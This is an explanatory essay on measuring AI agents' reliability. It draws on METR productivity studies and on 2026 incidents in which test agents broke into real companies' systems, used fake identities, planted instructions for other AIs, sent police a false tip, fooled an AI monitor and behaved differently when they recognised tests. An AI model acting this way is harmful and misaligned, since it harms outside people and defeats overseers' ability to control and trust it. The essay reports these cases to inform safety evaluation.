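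In August 2025, METR began a larger follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI seemed to cut working time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits the reduction was 4%, and that interval also included no effect. METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. *METR’s developer productivity research*, an engineer's commentary from April 2026, rightly objected to posts that presented the 18% as an established gain.

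The main problem with METR's trial was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld tasks because they might have to do them without it. Suppose a developer has 100 two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If she withholds 20 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be only 12.5%. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

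METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Respondents spent some of the time they saved on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, so they may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the illusion it found.

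### Engineers who changed their minds

Daily use of AI changed the behaviour of the developers in METR's trials more clearly than it changed any stated belief. One who had taken part in early 2025 liked using AI so much that they were "torn" about returning later that year. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Their reluctance to work without AI is good evidence that they found it valuable, but the first trial is a reason not to treat that reluctance as a measurement of speed.

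METR also changed its view, from reporting a slowdown in July 2025 to saying in February 2026 that developers were probably getting more of a speed-up than a year earlier. It based the later view mainly on conversations with participants, and called its new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The tools had improved in the meantime, so the later view doesn't mean the earlier one was wrong.

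On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast already felt "much too conservative". Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, compared with about 5 for the previous leader. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she still thought she needed to revise her forecast. By November the estimate for the best time horizon was about a working week, which showed that she was right.

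Cotra changed her mind about capability, which METR had measured, but engineers also have to decide how much to supervise an agent. In August 2026 the software engineer Simon Willison accepted that Claude Code's auto mode, which screens actions so that the user needn't approve each one, was better than constant requests for permission. He found the argument about confirmation fatigue convincing, but he still worried about accidental damage, and more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. A longer time horizon wouldn't be evidence that either risk had fallen.

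Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers, saw little reason to revise his views in November. According to Newsroom America, he told reporters that the models' weak results on METR's open-ended tasks didn't surprise him, and he welcomed the move towards testing models on such tasks.

### No common mile, no human error rate

AI agents have no agreed unit of work comparable to the mile, which robotaxi companies and their critics both use even though they disagree about benchmarks. Anthropic can count individual actions by its business customers' agents, but it can't reliably tell which actions belong to the same session. The unit matters because an error rate per action can be much lower than the error rate per task. If an agent makes one serious mistake per 1,000 actions, and its mistakes are independent, a 20-action task has a 2% chance of including at least one, and a 500-action task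 has a 39% chance. A developer could truthfully advertise this agent's error rate as 0.1% to a customer who sees serious mistakes in about 39% of 500-action tasks.

Hours of equivalent human work might be a fairer unit, since they would count a long task as more exposure than a short one. But people work at different speeds. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would make METR's horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The error hardly changed the doubling time, so hours may be precise enough for following a trend but not for setting a safety limit.

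Researchers also rarely measure how often people fail at the same tasks. METR's human times come only from successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed ones raised the agents' horizons by 28% to 47%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would do worse than accountants who succeed 99.9% of the time but better than those who succeed 80% of the time. To find out how they compare, researchers would need to give the agent and several professionals the same work and have reviewers mark it without knowing whether a person or the agent did it.

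AI agents also have no close counterpart to the crash reports that robotaxi companies must file. The existing incident-reporting rules for AI, in California and the European Union, cover grave events involving the most powerful models, so they won't produce a count of ordinary failures such as a wrong refund or a deleted file. Rabanser and colleagues want organisations that use agents to report and investigate incidents as other safety-critical industries do. Those reports would need to come with a count of the tasks attempted so that outsiders could calculate a failure rate. They can't do this for Zoox's crashes because its mileage isn't public.

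## Whether an AI agent's good record predicts its later behaviour

Even an accurate failure rate for an AI agent predicts next month's failures only if the rate stays constant. Software updates already make this assumption less reliable for robotaxis. It is even less likely to hold for AI agents, because developers replace the whole model within months and users keep giving it new kinds of work. In the summer of 2026, several developers found that their agents had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic staff had seen no sign of anything so serious in their pre-release checks.

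### Tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had done something similar.

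The tests were exercises in which an agent must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told each agent that the network was a simulation with no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. A misunderstanding with the contractor that built the exercises had left the internet connected. The models also lacked the safeguards against misuse that Anthropic adds for the public. They behaved differently:

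- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. In four separate runs it attacked that company and took data, and none of the four stopped after recognising that the target was real.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the agent used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
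- **An unreleased research model** broke into one organisation, concluded that it was real and stopped.

In July Anthropic judged these cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had acted on false information. It added cautiously that only the newest model had stopped. Six weeks later Anthropic had changed its view and thought the models had read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their task recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written. It had also found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying eight times to abandon its task.

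Anthropic found no sign that any model had pursued a goal of its own or tried to hide its actions. It also thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has asked the agent to attack anything.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July, after deliberately connecting its agents to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026;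 The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

Reports of milder cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes agents that got around restrictions on data or submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

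Anthropic called the real-world impact of the October cases minimal and attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. But these agents were doing ordinary jobs such as searching the web and filling in forms, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). September's reassurance about ordinary use therefore doesn't hold for persistence in general, though it may still hold for break-ins.

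In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos instead treats the OpenAI and Anthropic cases mainly as failures of containment, which long-established security practice could have prevented. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four break-ins. Isolation is a good solution for tests, but many agents need the internet to do their jobs, so their users can't cut them off from it.

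### What the task scores had missed

A score on a hacking exercise shows whether the agent found the hidden data, but not what it would do to get it. Persistence usually raises such scores, and it also led these agents to enter other people's systems.

Anthropic's account of how it chose the final version of Mythos 5 shows how easily a developer can make this mistake. It trained two versions. One practised on some impossible tasks, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The other did not practise on these tasks, and also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on tests of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended), but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose it because employees found it much more usable, and an engineer who had tried both versions for a week would probably have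 made the same choice. The company now says that leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's bad behaviour.

### A new model every few months

After the break-ins, Anthropic built simulated tasks that an agent could complete only by doing something it shouldn't, and tested eight models on them. The first column shows the share of hacking exercises in which the model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. The second shows the share of other technical tasks in which the model tried to escape its test environment.

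| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates are probably much higher than in normal use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The differences between models are more useful. Someone replacing Opus 4.7 with Mythos 5 would have got a model that did severe harm nearly four times as often. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape during the technical tasks, but it did severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises. A model's good record on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

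Mythos 5 also had a predecessor with a good record. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, monitoring found that the model had circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Anthropic later scored models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. The long-term trend is towards less biased reasoning, but a customer who moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 would have been using a model that scored worse.

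### Wider permissions and hostile users

AISI had given earlier models internet access too, and judged the risk acceptable. It admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The permission was the same, but a more capable agent could do far more with it. Users also tend to loosen permissions as they gain confidence. For example, automatic approvals rise as Claude Code users gain experience.

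Hostile users create another problem, because they look for an agent's weak points. Suppose that one email in 100,000 happens to contain wording that tricks an agent into forwarding private files. An office that receives 1,000 emails a week would expect a leak about every two years. Once a criminal discovers the wording, he can put it in every email he sends, and the office could have a leak every day even though the agent hasn't changed. Robotaxis face less of this problem because very few people on the road are trying to make them crash.

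Anthropic (2026) documents hostile use of its released models between December 2025 and August 2026. The attacker may also be another agent. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 tried to plant hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them.

### One fault in every copy

The four Opus 4.7 runs that attacked the same real company probably reveal one shared fault, much like the seven Waymos that drove into one construction zone.

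Copies of an agent can also influence each other. During AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. These runs therefore violated the zero-event formula's assumption that runs are independent.

A fault can even spread to the system meant to catch it. Anthropic tested one of its AI monitors, which check agents' work for signs of dangerous behaviour, on the record of the Mythos 5 break-in. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions because it accepted the agent's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An AI monitor is therefore a poor backup if the same bad argument can mislead both it and the agent.

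### When an agent mistakes a test for reality, or reality for a test

A driver who knows an examiner is in the car may drive more carefully than usual. Similarly, Anthropic found in 2025 that a model in simulated workplaces misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real.

If an agent can recognise tests, running more of them may add little evidence that it is safe. Suppose an agent recognises 99.9% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but makes a serious mistake in 1% of all other tasks. In 3,000 test runs it would fail to recognise about three, so it would have a 97% chance of a perfect score. A perfect score should then raise the engineer's belief that the agent is safe from 20% to only 20.5%. If the agent couldn't recognise tests, its chance of a perfect score would be less than one in a trillion, so the same result would be very strong evidence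 of safety.

In 2026 results from Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when their written reasoning described the environment as fake. The exercises could therefore make the models look worse than they are, although in the real break-ins, two of the models wrongly treated the live internet as a simulation. Anthropic suspects that training models mostly in simulations may make them assume they are in one when unsure.

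In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI reran the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its victims were imaginary. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation.

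Nobody yet knows how much of the recent improvement in models' behaviour is real. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behave better because of training or because they notice they are being tested. Developers may also fix the faults they already test for and leave others. Anthropic had made substantial progress on an earlier test in which models had resorted to blackmail, but in follow-up simulations described on its alignment blog, agents altered records and hid a code change.

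### One run in five, or one in 69 million

The incidents prove that these agents could do such things. How often they do them depends entirely on which runs one counts:

| Runs counted | Runs with serious unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 481 million records in Anthropic's widest search | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Anthropic's first search, of cybersecurity runs that might have reached the internet | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
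| AISI's runs of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |

The first rate is far too reassuring, because most of those agents had no chance to attack anyone. The last rate applies only to an unusually tempting situation, with a hard task, an open internet connection and the safeguards off. A hospital or a bank would want to know how often an agent misbehaves when it has access to real systems and can't finish its work by permitted means. Calculating that rate requires counting all such runs, including those in which the agent gave up. Anthropic doesn't know how often these conditions arise in ordinary use.

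AISI's figures allow some comparison between models because all the models attempted the same challenge. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in 44 runs, which by the zero-event formula shows only that their combined rate was below about 7%. The confirmed cases involving Meta and Google show that the problem isn't limited to Claude, but they don't show whose models do it most often.

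The number of known incidents also depends on how hard someone looks. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. The January break-in went undiscovered until August, and in the meantime Anthropic published a risk assessment of Opus 4.6. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported in February that the company called the risk from the model's own actions low but not negligible. That may have been right, but Anthropic didn't yet know that an early version of the model had already broken into a real organisation's systems.

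### What can't be done with a car

Investigators can't send Uber's test car down the same road in Tempe a hundred times and change one detail each time. Anthropic could do almost exactly that. It restarted Opus 4.7 from points in its attack and altered what the agent saw:

| Change to the record | Reruns in which the agent still engaged the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company had existed for years | 67% |
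| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| An explicit instruction from the operator | 0% |

The agent evidently responded much more to a lack of permission than to evidence that the company was real, which suggests that stating the limits clearly is a simple precaution. The reruns also showed that a single case can mislead. In July the research model had looked like the best behaved of the three because it stopped by itself. When Anthropic reran it from the same moment, it backed off only about 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour had probably been luck.

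Such experiments are limited because many of Anthropic's reruns covered a single step, while the original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. A live website may also have changed by the time anyone repeats the task. Still, a company that keeps full logs can learn far more from one bad run than a carmaker can from one crash.

Developers can also test AI agents fast enough to repeat the tests for each new model, whereas Waymo's cars drive too few miles between major updates to estimate a separate death rate for each version. At a million tasks a day, an agent could complete 3 million test runs in three days, although checking the results may take much longer.

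Many mistakes are reversible. A programmer can restore deleted code, and a developer can withdraw a faulty model from every customer at once. The harm from stolen data or a false accusation is harder to undo, so a sensible user might let an agent edit files freely but require approval for every message it sends.

Customers also get safeguards that the test versions lacked. Anthropic calculated that the classifiers that block dangerous requests on its public models would have stopped all three of the break-ins it first reported. The screening in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The safeguards are a good reason to expect fewer break-ins in public use, but they don't all work equally well on every model.

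### Risk reports as safety cases

A safety case for an AI model has to explain why the model's past behaviour is a guide to its future behaviour. Anthropic has partly developed one. In a 2025 pilot, it argued that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of "sabotage", which it defined as autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument about misaligned models into eight claims.

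Part of that argument is close to the constant-rate assumption. Anthropic infers from experience with earlier models that the new ones are unlikely to have an unknown, severe and pervasive fault. The doubts it lists include the possibilities that behaviour will change suddenly as models grow and that models recognise tests more often than it thinks.

Another claim is that known kinds of misalignment will probably do little harm. This claim needs re-examining, because in September Anthropic described the break-ins as severe examples of known kinds of misalignment and said they had changed its view of how serious the consequences could be.

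Nancy Leveson objects that people who write safety cases look for reassuring evidence. Her objection applies to Anthropic's Risk Report because the company was writing about its own products. The report includes a review by Claude, which is hardly independent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside review for METR, but it relies only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing.

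### Release in stages

Developers already release some models in stages. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, while anyone can use the related model Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards. This limits who can misuse Mythos 5 but leaves open what evidence would justify the next stage.

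Suppose a company lets an agent prepare 30,000 payments while staff check each one, and decides beforehand that a single error will keep those checks in place. If all the payments are correct, the company can be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than one in 10,000 wrong. It could then let the agent make small payments alone. The result would not cover fraudulent invoices or a replacement model, so the company should also decide beforehand which changes would require staff to check every payment again.

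Limits set in advance are useful only if developers notice when they have crossed them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. That may have been a sensible correction, but a developer that sets its own limits can also loosen them when they become inconvenient.

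Some politicians want developers to wait. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress noted that OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards. The letter asked whether Anthropic would pause comparable training or releases until METR had finished investigating the break-ins.

### Denominators and outside testers

AISI's report on its own incident is a good model for others because it gives the number of runs, the number that went wrong and the models involved. Public databases can't provide this information alone. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, records the break-ins at three organisations, but only the developer knows how many comparable runs went well. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton have called for organisations that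 use agents to report incidents too. For now, most developers decide what to count and when to publish it.

A low violation rate per response can also add up to a substantial risk over a long run. Mythos Preview's rate was under 0.01% per response, but one of the Opus 4.7 runs involved more than 2,000 actions. If each action carried an independent risk of 0.01%, a run that long would have about a 19% chance of including at least one violation.

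Outside testers could check both the counts and the units if developers gave them the records. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's break-ins runs for an initial eight weeks. It covers records from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information. This is far more access than Jurkovic and colleagues had. AISI also intends to have METR review AISI's own incident.

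Outside testing carries its own risks. A contractor built the exercises that led to Anthropic's break-ins, and AISI was itself an outside tester. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This makes the tests safer but less like the work customers will give the agents.

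Giving testers access also persuades sceptics less if the testers can't publish what they find, as with METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic's research.
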